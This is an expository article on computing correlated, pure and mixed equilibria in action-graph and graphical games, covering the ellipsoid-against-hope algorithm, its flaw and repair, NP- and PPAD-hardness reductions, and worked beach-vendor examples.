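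A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles such that, if a trusted mediator draws a profile and privately recommends to each player their action in it, no player can gain on average by choosing a different action while the others follow their recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a correlated equilibrium.

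The conditions are linear in the probabilities of the profiles. If driver 1 is told to stop, obeying instead of going loses 1 when driver 2 also stops and gains 1 when driver 2 goes. Obeying is therefore best if

x(stop, go) ≥ x(stop, stop),

where x is the probability of a profile and driver 1's action comes first. Three similar inequalities cover the other recommendations. A linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, can then find a solution. It can also find the best correlated equilibrium for any linear goal, such as the drivers' total payoff. That is achieved by choosing (stop, stop), (stop, go) and (go, stop) with probability 1/3 each, which gives each driver 10/3.

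As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, this takes time polynomial in the number of action profiles. The mediator may link the players' actions in any way, so the program needs a separate variable for each profile, not just a few probabilities per player. With 20 vendors choosing among five spots, there are 5²⁰ variables, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. There are only 400 incentive conditions, one for each vendor and each pair of recommended and alternative spots.

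### The ellipsoid method against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) found a way to handle the huge number of variables. Their method is easiest to see in a game that later exposed a flaw in it. Three players each choose to work or rest. Each player earns the number of players who work, or 0 if all three work.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with a variable for each inequality of the first and an inequality for each variable. The dual here has a variable for each incentive condition, and we can think of this variable as the rate at which a player switches from one action to another. The dual's constraints require that, in every action profile, the rate of each possible switch times the payoff the player would gain from it, summed over all possible switches, is at least 1.

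Suppose all three players switch from rest to work at rate w and from work to rest at rate z. The totals are:

| Number of players working | Total gain from switching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3w |
| 1 | 2w − z |
| 2 | −2w − 2z |
| 3 | 6z |

The rates can't be negative, so the total with two players working never reaches 1, and the dual has no solution in this game. The dual has no solution in any other game either, so by linear programming duality every game has a correlated equilibrium.

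Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's proof builds on one by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler. For any rates, each player has a mixed strategy that the switching leaves unchanged, with as much probability flowing into each action as out of it. If the players use these strategies independently, the average gain from switching is 0. In the example, if w and z are both 1, each player works with probability 1/2, and the average total is (3 + 3·1 + 3·(−4) + 6)/8 = 0. Since the average is 0 for any rates, no rates give every profile a total of at least 1.

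To turn this into an algorithm, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on the dual. This method searches for a solution by shrinking the region that could contain one, and it doesn't need to read all the inequalities, only to find one that fails at a given point. They call their version "ellipsoid against hope" because they already know that there is no solution. It works like this:

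1. Start with a ball of possible rates, large enough to contain a solution if there were any.
2. At the centre of the region, compute the mixed strategies that the switching leaves unchanged. Average the dual's inequalities over the profiles these strategies produce. The averaged inequality requires a total of at least 1, but the total at the centre is 0, so it fails there.
3. Cut away the part of the region where this inequality fails, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and go back to step 2.
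4. Stop when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, which takes a polynomial number of steps.
5. Use a small linear program to find weights for mixing the strategies from all the cuts, so that the mixture satisfies every incentive condition.

The program in step 5 has one variable for each cut instead of one for each profile. Each coefficient is the probability of an action times the difference between two expected payoffs, which the player-by-player method computes.

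The mediator draws one of the cuts according to the weights, then draws each player's action independently from the strategies for that cut. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden applied the algorithm to many kinds of compact games, including graphical, congestion, polymatrix and local-effect games. Jiang and colleagues extended it to action-graph games.

### The flaw and its repair

Step 5 works only if the averaged inequalities have no common solution. The ellipsoid method rules out solutions inside the starting ball, but Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010) showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* that solutions may still exist far outside it.

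In the game of work and rest, the algorithm treats the three players identically, so every cut comes from all of them working with the same rational probability. The averaged inequality permits rates of about w = 7,900 and z = 5,800 if that probability is 0.58, and about w = 22 million and z = 16 million if it is 0.5774. For any finite list of rational probabilities, large enough rates in the right proportion satisfy all the inequalities at once.

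Only the probability 1/√3 would rule out these solutions, and it is irrational. It is also the probability of working in the only correlated equilibrium of this symmetric mixed kind, so the algorithm can never find an exact equilibrium. Yet the game has simple equilibria in which two players work and one rests. Everyone then earns 2, while a worker who switched to resting would earn 1 and a rester who switched to working would earn 0.

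Starting with a larger ball doesn't help, because the algorithm then has to round its probabilities more finely. This makes the fractions in the averaged inequalities longer, and longer fractions require an even larger ball. Stein and colleagues instead capped the rates at 1/ε, so the size of the starting ball no longer depends on the fractions. This gives an ε-correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε on average by disobeying. The running time is polynomial in the length of the game's description and the number of digits of ε.

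*Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) repairs the exact algorithm by changing step 2. If the total gain averages 0 over many profiles, at least one profile has a total of 0 or less, and that profile's inequality can serve as the cut. The new step finds such a profile by fixing the players' actions one at a time, each time choosing an action that keeps the average total gain over the remaining profiles at 0 or below.

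With both rates equal to 1 in the example, everyone starts out working with probability 1/2:

| Player whose action is fixed | Average total if they rest | Average total if they work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | work |
| 2 | −3/2 | 1 | rest |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | work |

At each stage, the averages come from expected payoffs, so this also takes polynomial time. The resulting profile has two workers and a total of −4. Its inequality is one of the dual's original ones, with coefficients no longer than before, so the original starting ball remains large enough. This inequality alone has no solution, because every switch loses money. Step 5 can therefore give the profile probability 1, which is the simple equilibrium that the earlier algorithm could not find.

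Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm always finds an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. The equilibrium uses at most one more profile than there are incentive conditions, so a mediator can store the full list. The limit is 81 of the 625 profiles for four vendors and 401 of the 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but isn't necessarily fast. The bound on the number of ellipsoid steps grows with the sixth power of the number of rates. For four vendors the bound is nearly 10¹⁴, whereas the direct linear program has 625 variables. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that better estimates would lower the bound, and that their cuts remove more of the region than the averaged ones but take longer to compute.

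Players can also approach correlated equilibria by learning. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden describe a rule by Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell for players who repeat a game. Each player switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much they regret not having played it before. Over time, the players' joint behaviour approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The rule is much simpler than the ellipsoid method, but the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε. If that power is 2, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds.

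### Choosing among correlated equilibria

None of these methods lets the mediator choose which equilibrium to find. For the traffic light, a linear program could maximise the drivers' total payoff, but this is often NP-hard in compact games. With this objective, each inequality in the dual depends on the total payoff of a profile. When all the rates are 0, finding a violated inequality means finding a profile whose total payoff exceeds a given number. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that this maximisation is NP-hard for graphical, polymatrix and congestion games, so it is also NP-hard for action-graph games in general. They gave polynomial-time algorithms for anonymous games and for graphical games of bounded treewidth. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) extends this approach to further classes of games.

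Later work has mostly extended the ellipsoid approach to games in which players make many decisions. *Multilinear Games* uses it to compute coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear the recommendation. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for exact equilibria in games with several moves, where players can deviate only by applying a linear function to the recommended strategy.

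## Pure-strategy equilibria

Unlike a correlated equilibrium, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be hard. Rock, paper, scissors has no pure equilibrium. If both players show the same sign, either could win by changing it, and if the signs differ, the loser could. The game is symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium. When one exists, it is easier to defend as a prediction than a mixed equilibrium because nobody has to choose at random.

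To check a proposed pure equilibrium, a program compares each player's payoff with what that player would earn from every other action. This takes at most n|A| table lookups in a basic action-graph game with n players and |A| actions. The beach game needs 20, for 4 current payoffs and 16 alternatives. Finding an equilibrium by checking every action profile, however, takes time proportional to the size of the normal form.

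In a symmetric game, a program only has to check one action profile per configuration. Players who choose the same action earn the same payoff and have the same alternatives, so either all the action profiles with a given configuration are equilibria or none are. There are C(n + |A| − 1, |A| − 1) configurations, which is polynomial in n if the number of actions is fixed. In games with several player types, the program counts the players of each type separately. The ice cream vendor game with ten vendors of each type has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ action profiles but only 286³, or about 23 million, combinations of counts.

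Checking every configuration for an equilibrium becomes impractical when there are many actions. With 20 vendors choosing among 50 spots, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ configurations, although the action graph stores only 74,340 payoffs.

### The three equilibria of the beach game

Four vendors on five spots have 5⁴ = 625 action profiles but only C(8, 4) = 70 configurations. In 65 of these configurations, at least two vendors share a spot, and each vendor who shares a spot earns at most 6. Such a vendor would earn at least 12 − 3 = 9 by moving to an empty spot, because a vendor has only three competitors, so none of these 65 configurations is an equilibrium.

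In the other five configurations, every vendor stands alone and one spot is empty. Each vendor earns at least 10 and would earn at most 6 by joining another, so only moves to the empty spot matter. The table lists the vendors' payoffs from west to east, before and after each one moves there while the others stay put.

| Vendors at spots 1 to 5 | Payoffs now | Payoffs after moving to the empty spot | Equilibrium |
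|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,1,1) | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 10, 11, 11, 10 | yes |
| (1,0,1,1,1) | 12, 11, 10, 11 | 11, 11, 10, 10 | yes |
| (1,1,1,0,1) | 11, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 10, 11, 11 | yes |
| (0,1,1,1,1) | 11, 10, 10, 11 | 12, 11, 11, 11 | no |
| (1,1,1,1,0) | 11, 10, 10, 11 | 11, 11, 11, 12 | no |

Each equilibrium contains two ties, and each tied move leads to one of the other two equilibria. All three are still equilibria because a vendor gains nothing by making a tied move. But the ties mean that the beach game has no strict equilibrium, in which every switch would lower the player's payoff.

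All three equilibria have a potential of 2, the lowest possible, and a total payoff of 44. Each comes from 4! = 24 action profiles, so 72 of the 625 profiles are pure equilibria.

### Turning a circuit into a game

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that deciding whether an action-graph game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if the action graph has treewidth 1 or there is only one player type. The problem is in NP because a proposed equilibrium can be checked in polynomial time. The proof of NP-hardness is a reduction from circuit satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some input makes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output true.

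The game has one player for each input and each gate, and each player chooses between two private actions, true and false. An input player earns 0 either way. A gate player earns 1 for choosing the gate's correct output, given the choices of the players who feed the gate, and 0 otherwise. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the gate players therefore compute the circuit correctly for the inputs chosen.

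Two more players each choose a side of a coin. Player 2 earns 1 if the sides differ and 0 if they match. If the circuit outputs true, player 1 always earns 0, so any outcome where the sides differ is stable. If it outputs false, player 1 earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, so the two play Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output true.

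For example, the circuit "x AND NOT x" becomes a game with five players. The NOT player must choose the opposite of x, so the AND player always chooses false. One of the coin players can then always gain by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If an OR gate replaces the AND gate, the output is always true, and the game has pure equilibria.

The action graph of this game has the shape of the circuit, so its treewidth can be large. Daskalakis and colleagues reduce the treewidth to 1 by adding players who must copy a gate player's choice in every equilibrium, although no path in the graph connects them to the gate player. Each edge that carries a gate's output then starts from a separate copy, which splits the graph into small trees. This doesn't make the problem easier, because the action graph doesn't show which actions belong to the same player, and one player's choice can link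 two trees that have no edge between them.

For the case with a single player type, they return to the game without copies and let every player choose any action. The game still has as many players as pairs of actions. Both actions in a pair now give a payoff of −1 if more than one player chooses from that pair. When that happens, another pair must be empty, and a player who moved there would earn at least 0. So in a pure equilibrium, exactly one player chooses from each pair, and that player faces the same choice as before.

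In this version, the in-degree stays bounded but the treewidth doesn't. Copies no longer help, because the edges used to detect crowding join the two actions of each pair and reconnect every copy to its original. Vincent Conitzer had already proved in unpublished work that the symmetric case is NP-complete, even if no action has more than three neighbours.

### An algorithm for symmetric games

Neither proof covers games with few player types and a tree-like action graph. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Action Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2007) proposed a polynomial-time algorithm for symmetric games of this kind. Jiang warns on his homepage that the published version contains a bug and refers readers to his 2011 thesis for a correction.

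The algorithm starts with a tree decomposition of the action graph, ignoring the directions of its edges. For the beach, the bags are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}. For each bag, the algorithm lists all possible counts on the bag's actions and their neighbours, and keeps those in which no player choosing an action in the bag would gain by moving to another action in it. It then merges these partial solutions bag by bag.

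The neighbours of bag {1,2} include spot 3. There are 35 ways to place up to four vendors on these three spots, with any others further east, and 17 of them are partial solutions:

- (1,1,0) passes, because each vendor earns 11 and would earn 6 by joining the other.
- (0,1,1) fails, because the vendor at spot 2 earns 11 and would earn 12 at spot 1.
- (2,2,0) passes, because each vendor earns 4 and would earn 3 at the other spot. These vendors would be better off at spot 3, but the program hasn't checked moves to that spot yet.

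Bag {2,3} has spots 1 and 4 as neighbours, so its partial solutions give counts for spots 1 to 4. The program merges the two bags by matching partial solutions that agree on the counts at spots 1, 2 and 3. It also checks moves between spots 1 and 3, which don't share a bag. This leaves 22 of the 70 possible counts on spots 1 to 4. Every extension of (2,2,0) is ruled out, because a vendor at spot 2 could earn 11 by moving to spot 3. Adding bag {3,4} leaves nine configurations, and adding {4,5} leaves the three equilibria.

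With five spots, the program might as well check all 70 configurations directly. On a longer beach, it saves work by forgetting the exact counts at spots it has left behind. For each partial solution, it only records:

- the counts on the current bag and its neighbours;
- the total number of players on all the actions processed so far;
- the lowest payoff among players on processed actions outside the current bag;
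- the highest payoff that a player from further away could get by moving to one of those actions.

After the first merge on the beach, the partial solution (1,1,0,1) has two vendors on the processed spots 1 to 3. Of these spots, only spot 1 is outside the current bag {2,3}. The vendor there earns 11, and a vendor arriving from further away would earn 12/2 − 1 = 5. The record therefore consists of the four counts and the numbers 2, 11 and 5.

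When the program merges two partial solutions, their counts must agree wherever they overlap, and the total number of players must not exceed n. At the last merge, it must equal n. No player may gain by switching to an action in the other part. For players and actions away from the current bags, checking this takes two comparisons, since the lowest payoff in each part must be at least the highest payoff a player could get by moving to the other. These players all have the same alternatives in the other part, so if the worst-off player cannot gain by moving, none of them can. For players in or next to the current bags, the program calculates the payoffs from the recorded counts.

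If two partial solutions have the same record, either both can be extended to an equilibrium of the whole game or neither can, so the program needs to keep only one copy of the record. In 2005, Ieong and colleagues had already used the lowest current payoff and the highest entry payoff for congestion games in which every action uses a single facility. The action graphs of these games have only self-edges, so every profitable move leads to another part of the graph.

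### What went wrong in 2007

The original algorithm used the same entry payoff for every outsider. This is wrong for a player moving from a neighbouring action, because leaving that action changes the counts. In the configuration (0,1,1,1,1), the vendor at spot 2 would earn 12 by moving to spot 1, but the original test gives 11 because it still counts that vendor at spot 2. On the beach, the mistake doesn't change the answer, since the vendors at spots 3 and 4 also want to move. But suppose a single vendor stands at a spot that always pays 12, and the spot next to it pays 12.5 minus the number of vendors at the first spot. If the two spots were in different parts, the test would wrongly accept this position.

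Jiang and Leyton-Brown had noticed the problem by their conference talk in July 2007. In their slides, they distinguish players who arrive from neighbouring actions, and they require bounded in-degree as well as bounded treewidth. The version in Jiang's thesis checks such moves from the recorded counts and needs only bounded treewidth.

### Why the tables stay small

In a graph with treewidth w, a bag has at most w + 1 actions. If each action has at most I neighbours, a record contains at most (w + 1)(I + 1) counts. There are C(n + m, m) ways to choose m counts that add up to at most n. The number of players on processed actions has at most n + 1 values, and the two payoffs in the record come from the game's tables, apart from placeholders for empty parts. If w and I are fixed, the number of records is therefore polynomial in the length of the game's description.

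Jiang's proof doesn't need a bound on the maximum in-degree I. The description of a symmetric game lists, for each action, a payoff for every possible combination of its neighbours' counts. A large in-degree therefore lengthens both the description and the list of records, and the number of records stays polynomial in the description's length.

On the beach with 50 spots and 20 vendors, a record has at most four counts, which can take C(24, 4) = 10,626 combinations. Multiplying this by 21 possible totals and at most 211 values for each of the two payoffs gives fewer than 10¹⁰ records, many of which can never occur. This bound is still large, but it is about a ten-millionth of the number of configurations.

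The same approach works for a street with shops on both sides, whose action graph has treewidth 2 however long the street is. It doesn't work well for a square grid of spots, because the treewidth grows with the grid's side length.

The game has a pure equilibrium if at least one record remains after the last merge. The program finds one by going back through the bags and choosing records that fit together. It can also find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff by storing the players' total payoff in each record and, when two records differ only in this total, keeping the one with the higher total.

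### Several player types

With k player types, the program keeps separate counts, totals and payoffs for each type, and it still runs in polynomial time if both k and the treewidth are fixed. If the number of types can grow, even treewidth 1 is not enough for polynomial time, as the circuit game with copies shows.

Some games with many types are still easy, including graphical games on trees with a bounded number of neighbours per player. To cover these, Jiang adds a node to the action graph for each player type, with an edge to every action that players of the type can choose and every action whose payoff they can affect. A tree decomposition of the larger graph then keeps the bags in which a type matters next to each other. Once the program has processed all of a type's actions, it no longer has to record anything about that type's players, because they can't move to any unprocessed action.

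### Graphical games

Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games*, showed that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the treewidth is bounded and the payoffs are in tables. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2006), in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, reached a similar result by translating the game into a probabilistic model on a graph. Both algorithms process the bags of a tree decomposition, as Jiang's does, but they don't need entry payoffs, because the actions of a player's neighbours determine the payoffs of all that player's alternatives.

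A graphical game can be easy even when its treewidth is high. If every player affects every other, the treewidth is one less than the number of players, but the payoff tables are as large as the normal form, so a program can check every profile in polynomial time. Jiang and Safari (2010) found in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games* that, for graphical games with bounded in-degree, the only easy classes of graphs are those whose treewidth is bounded after repeatedly removing players who affect nobody. These players can be ignored at first because they can always choose a best response after everyone else has settled.

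For each bag, the standard algorithm records the actions of the players in the bag and of everyone who affects them. If each player has α actions and is affected by at most Δ others, and the treewidth is w, the running time grows roughly as α^((Δ+1)w). Thomas and van Leeuwen (2015) published an algorithm that seemed to remove Δ from the exponent. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lampis and Lu, 2026) showed that their algorithm is wrong and that no algorithm can remove Δ from the exponent unless FPT = W[1]. Most theorists reject that equality, which would, for example, make it much easier to find k nodes of a graph that are all adjacent to each other.

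Lampis and Lu reduced the exponent to ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋w, because a bag doesn't need to include all the neighbours of its players. With two actions per player, three neighbours and a treewidth of 10, the factor falls from 2⁴⁰ to 2³⁰. The idea may also help with action-graph games, since Jiang's algorithm adds neighbours to its bags in the same way.

### Congestion, local-effect and resource graph games

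Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Fabrikant and colleagues showed in 2004 that the problem is complete for PLS, a class of problems about finding a solution that no small change improves. Theorists doubt that PLS-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Players who switch to better actions one at a time always reach an equilibrium, but they may need exponentially many moves. Finding an equilibrium is easier in some special cases, such as when each action uses a single facility or when all players choose routes between the same two points of a network.

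Local-effect games don't always have a pure equilibrium, and Juliane Dunkel and Andreas Schulz proved in 2006 that computing one is hard in general. Daskalakis and colleagues say that these hardness results and those for action-graph games don't imply each other. But local-effect games are symmetric, so Jiang's algorithm can solve them in polynomial time if their payoffs are given as tables and the graph has bounded treewidth.

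Jiang, Chan and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Resource Graph Games*, let players choose several nodes at once. A player can then have exponentially many pure strategies, so even checking whether a pure-strategy profile is an equilibrium may be hard. Suppose a single player can choose any set of nodes in an undirected graph and, for each chosen node, earns 1 minus the number of its neighbours also in the set. The player's best choice is a largest set with no two nodes adjacent, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

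## Mixed equilibria: hard cases and an approximation scheme

A mixed equilibrium always exists, but finding one can still be hard. Daskalakis and colleagues studied how the difficulty depends on two properties of an action-graph game, the treewidth of its graph and the number of player types. Their paper exists in a version from 2008 and a revised one from 2009, and the two differ in ways that matter below. With some later results added, the map looks like this:

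| | Few player types | Many player types |
|---|---|---|
| Low treewidth | polynomial time in the game's size and 1/ε, if the in-degree is also bounded | PPAD-complete, even at treewidth 1 |
| High treewidth | PPAD-complete, even with one type | PPAD-complete |

All the entries concern finding an ε-equilibrium. Action-graph games reduce to two-player games, so this problem is always in PPAD, and proving PPAD-completeness only requires showing hardness.

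### Rounding an equilibrium

The algorithm for the easy case looks for an equilibrium in which all players of a type use the same strategy. One always exists, but its probabilities may be irrational. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that an approximate equilibrium can be found by trying only strategies whose probabilities are all multiples of a small number δ.

Suppose there is one player type, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and no action has more than d neighbours. Suppose also that we round each probability in an exact equilibrium up or down to a multiple of δ, keeping the sum at 1 and leaving zeros at zero. An opponent affects an action's payoff only by choosing one of its neighbours. Rounding changes the probability of each neighbour by at most δ, so we can match the random draws before and after rounding so that the opponent's choice of neighbour, if any, differs with probability at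 most δd. With n − 1 opponents, the configuration on the neighbours differs with probability less than δdn, so the action's expected payoff changes by less than this amount.

Before rounding, no action had a higher expected payoff than those in the support. After rounding, the expected payoff of an action in the support is therefore at most 2δdn below that of the best action. The 2009 version gives a bound of 4δdn, which is correct but twice as large as necessary.

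The beach game has an equilibrium in which every vendor chooses spots 1 to 5 with probabilities of about 0.230, 0.175, 0.190, 0.175 and 0.230, and earns about 7.94. With δ = 0.05, these probabilities round to 0.25, 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. The five spots then give payoffs of 7.753, 8.210, 7.956, 8.210 and 7.753, so the best spot beats the worst by 0.46, or about 5% of the range of payoffs, which run from 3 to 12. The bound 2δdn, which has to cover the worst possible game, is 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 4 = 1.2, or 120% of the range, so it guarantees nothing here.

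### Passing tables up a tree

In an exact equilibrium of this kind, every action in the support has the same payoff and no other action has a higher one. This payoff isn't known in advance, so the program tries every multiple of ε/2 between 0 and 1 as a target v. For each v, it searches for a rounded strategy in which every action in the support has a payoff within ε/2 of v and every other action has a payoff of at most v + ε/2. No action's payoff then exceeds that of an action in the support by more than ε, so the strategy is an ε-equilibrium even under the stricter definition. The program compares each action only with v, so it never has to compare two distant actions.

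Suppose the action graph is a tree in which each action has at most two children. The program builds a table for each action, starting at the leaves. Each entry holds the probability of the action, the probabilities of its children, the total probability w of the action and everything below it, and the target v. The program marks an entry as possible if some choice of probabilities further down fits these numbers and gives every action below the current one an acceptable payoff. An action's payoff depends on its parent's probability, so the program can check it only when it builds the parent's table.

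The beach is a single-branch tree rooted at spot 1. The following entries lead to the rounded strategy above. To keep the beach payoffs in their original units, the example uses ε = 0.5 and a target of 8, so an acceptable payoff lies between 7.75 and 8.25.

| Table | Entry | Payoffs checked at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Spot 5 | probability 0.25, total 0.25 | none |
| Spot 4 | probability 0.15, child 0.25, total 0.40 | spot 5 pays 7.753 |
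| Spot 3 | probability 0.20, child 0.15, total 0.60 | spot 4 pays 8.210 |
| Spot 2 | probability 0.15, child 0.20, total 0.75 | spot 3 pays 7.956 |
| Spot 1 | probability 0.25, child 0.15, total 1 | spot 2 pays 8.210, spot 1 pays 7.753 |

The entry for spot 3 no longer contains the probability of spot 5. That probability matters further west only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, and the entry's total includes it. Once the root has an entry with a total of 1, the program goes back down the tree to read off a complete strategy.

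### The cost

The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, which makes the algorithm a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. But the polynomial is large. Daskalakis and colleagues set δ = ε/(2dn) in the 2008 version. With four players, three neighbours per action and ε = 0.1, δ is 1/240, so each probability has 241 possible values and there are 21 targets. A table then has 241⁴ × 21 entries, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. At one bit per entry, the table for each action takes nearly 9 GB.

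Even this δ is slightly too large for the proof. Rounding can shift a payoff by almost ε/2, which uses up the whole tolerance, and the nearest target may be another ε/4 away. Halving δ fixes this but makes the tables 16 times as large, about 10¹² entries each.

On the beach, each spot has at most one child, so one of the four probabilities is always 0 and the table shrinks to about 290 million entries. A program could instead test every rounded strategy, since there are only about 144 million ways to divide 240 units of probability among five spots. The tables are worthwhile when there are many actions. With 50 spots there are more than 10⁵⁵ rounded strategies, while the algorithm needs 50 tables of the same size, because δ depends on the number of players and neighbours but not on the number of actions.

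Doubling the number of players makes a table 16 times as large, and each additional decimal digit of accuracy makes it about 100,000 times as large. The table also has to include more probabilities if an action has more neighbours, so the algorithm needs a bound on the in-degree. The 2008 version leaves open whether a better algorithm could do without this bound, as Jiang's algorithm for pure equilibria does.

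If the graph has low treewidth but isn't a tree, the program processes the bags of a tree decomposition instead of single actions. If there are several player types, it has to keep the probabilities and targets of all types in the same table, because a vendor's payoff depends on everyone nearby, whatever their type. With k types, the size of the table is raised to the power k, so two types increase it from 7 × 10¹⁰ to about 5 × 10²¹.

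### Many types that stay apart

The number of types can grow without making the game hard to solve, as long as only a few types matter in any part of the graph. Suppose a town sells licences for stretches of five neighbouring spots on a long beach, and no spot belongs to more than three stretches. The number of types grows with the length of the beach, but the program can stop tracking a type once it has passed the last spot in that type's stretch.

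Daskalakis and colleagues express this condition using the agent-augmented action graph. Like the graph in Jiang's algorithm for pure equilibria, it has an extra node for each player type, but this node is joined only to the actions that players of that type can choose. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if this larger graph has a tree decomposition of bounded width in which each bag has a bounded number of neighbouring bags. The beach with licences meets the condition, as does any tree of bounded degree in which each type's actions form a connected piece and each action is open to a bounded number of types.

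### Copying a player without connecting the graph

Treewidth 1 alone does not make mixed equilibria easy to compute. The proof starts from graphical games in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Finding an ε-equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks like a power of 1/n. The usual encoding gives each player its own two actions, here true and false, but the resulting action graph can have treewidth as large as that of the original graph.

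To break the graph into small trees, Daskalakis and colleagues use the copy gadget, which the section on pure equilibria mentioned briefly. For a player X, the gadget adds a copy C and a go-between G. G bets either that X chooses true or that C does:

| Action | Payoff | Edge from |
|---|---|---|
| G bets on X | 1 if X chooses true, otherwise 0 | X's true |
| G bets on C | 1 if C chooses true, otherwise 0 | C's true |
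| C chooses true | −1 if G bets on C, otherwise 1 | G's bet on C |
| C chooses false | 0 | none |

Let x and y be the probabilities that X and C choose true. If y were greater than x, G would always bet on C. C would then lose 1 by choosing true, so it would always choose false and y would be 0, contradicting y > x. If y were less than x, G would always bet on X, C would always choose true, and y would be 1, contradicting y < x. So y equals x in every equilibrium.

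No path of edges connects X's actions to C's, because G's two bets have no edge between them.

Each player gets three copies, one for each neighbour, and every edge to a neighbour starts from the copy for that neighbour. This splits the graph into trees with at most 10 nodes. A game with 100 players becomes one with 700 players, 1,400 actions and at most 3,700 payoffs. Its graph has treewidth 1, no action has more than three incoming edges, and every player is a separate type.

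An approximate equilibrium of the new game gives a less precise approximate equilibrium of the original. If no player can gain more than ε² by deviating in the new game, then for small ε each copy's probability is within ε of the original's. Suppose y exceeds x by more than ε. Then G bets on X with probability less than ε, since otherwise G could gain more than ε² by switching. C therefore loses almost 1 whenever it chooses true, so it can do so with probability at most about ε², which contradicts y > ε. A similar argument applies if y is too small. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that any (ε²/144)-equilibrium of the new game gives an ε-equilibrium of the original one. The three copies that affect a payoff are each off by at most ε/12, so together they shift it by at most ε/4 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

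The agent-augmented graph shows why the approximation scheme can't solve these games. Its node for G is joined to both of G's bets, which reconnects X to C. With all such nodes added, the treewidth is at least that of the original graphical game.

### Few types and majority votes

With few types, one can't give every player private actions, so Daskalakis and colleagues use many players to represent each player of the graphical game. Each original player again corresponds to a pair of actions, true and false, but many players can choose from the same pair. The action that more players choose in a pair counts as the original player's choice. A player who chooses "true" in pair i gets the payoff that original player i would get from true, given the majority choices in the neighbouring pairs, plus a bonus of 100 if at most c players choose from pair i.

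The bonus keeps every pair occupied. Suppose there are 3c players for each pair. At most c of them can collect the bonus at any one pair, so some player collects it with probability at most 1/3 and earns less than 35 on average. If a pair open to this player had fewer than c other players at least 35% of the time, the player would earn at least 35 by moving there. In equilibrium, each pair therefore has c or more players at least about 65% of the time.

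The votes in different pairs must also be independent, like the original players' choices. Daskalakis and colleagues colour the original players so that each player and their neighbours have different colours, and let each type of player in the new game use the pairs of only one colour. A different type then decides each vote that affects a given payoff. The 2009 version gives every colour the same number of players, which works only if the colours cover similar numbers of pairs. Allocating 3c players to each pair avoids this problem.

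The construction translates an approximate equilibrium back by having each original player choose true with the probability that true wins the vote. If that probability is at least ε, at least c/6 players in the crowd choose true on average. There are 3cn players in total, so at least one of them chooses it with probability 1/(18n) or more. In an ε²-equilibrium, this probability times the gap between the best action's payoff and true's payoff is at most ε², so the gap is less than ε if ε is below 1/(18n). With 100 original players, ε must be below 1/1800. Since the proof takes c greater than 64/ε², the crowd then has more than 60 billion players, so the construction is polynomial but of no practical use.

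### How many types are enough

The two versions of the paper give four different answers to how many player types the hardness result needs. In the 2009 version, the introduction gives 10 and the theorem gives 3, while the proof covers 4 and remarks that a slight change reduces this to 3. The number 10 probably comes from an earlier draft. A player with three neighbours has at most six neighbours of neighbours, so each player's colour must differ from those of at most nine others, and 10 colours are always enough. Four colours suffice because the problem stays PPAD-complete for graphical games that have such a colouring with four colours.

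The 2008 version claimed the result for a single type, but its proof doesn't establish that the votes are independent. Suppose four players always choose true in pair 1 and five choose false, and the same holds in pair 2. One more player chooses true in pair 1 or true in pair 2 with equal probability. A tie counts as true, so exactly one of the two pairs is true, and the votes are perfectly correlated. An equilibrium of the new game could contain players like this, and we could then infer little from it about the original game.

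A two-player game is k-sparse if each row and column of both players' payoff tables has at most k nonzero entries. As an action-graph game, it has two types and in-degree at most k, because an action needs edges only from the opposing actions that give it a nonzero payoff. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proves that approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for 10-sparse games. The problem is therefore already hard for action-graph games with two types and bounded in-degree, one type fewer than in the 2009 theorem.

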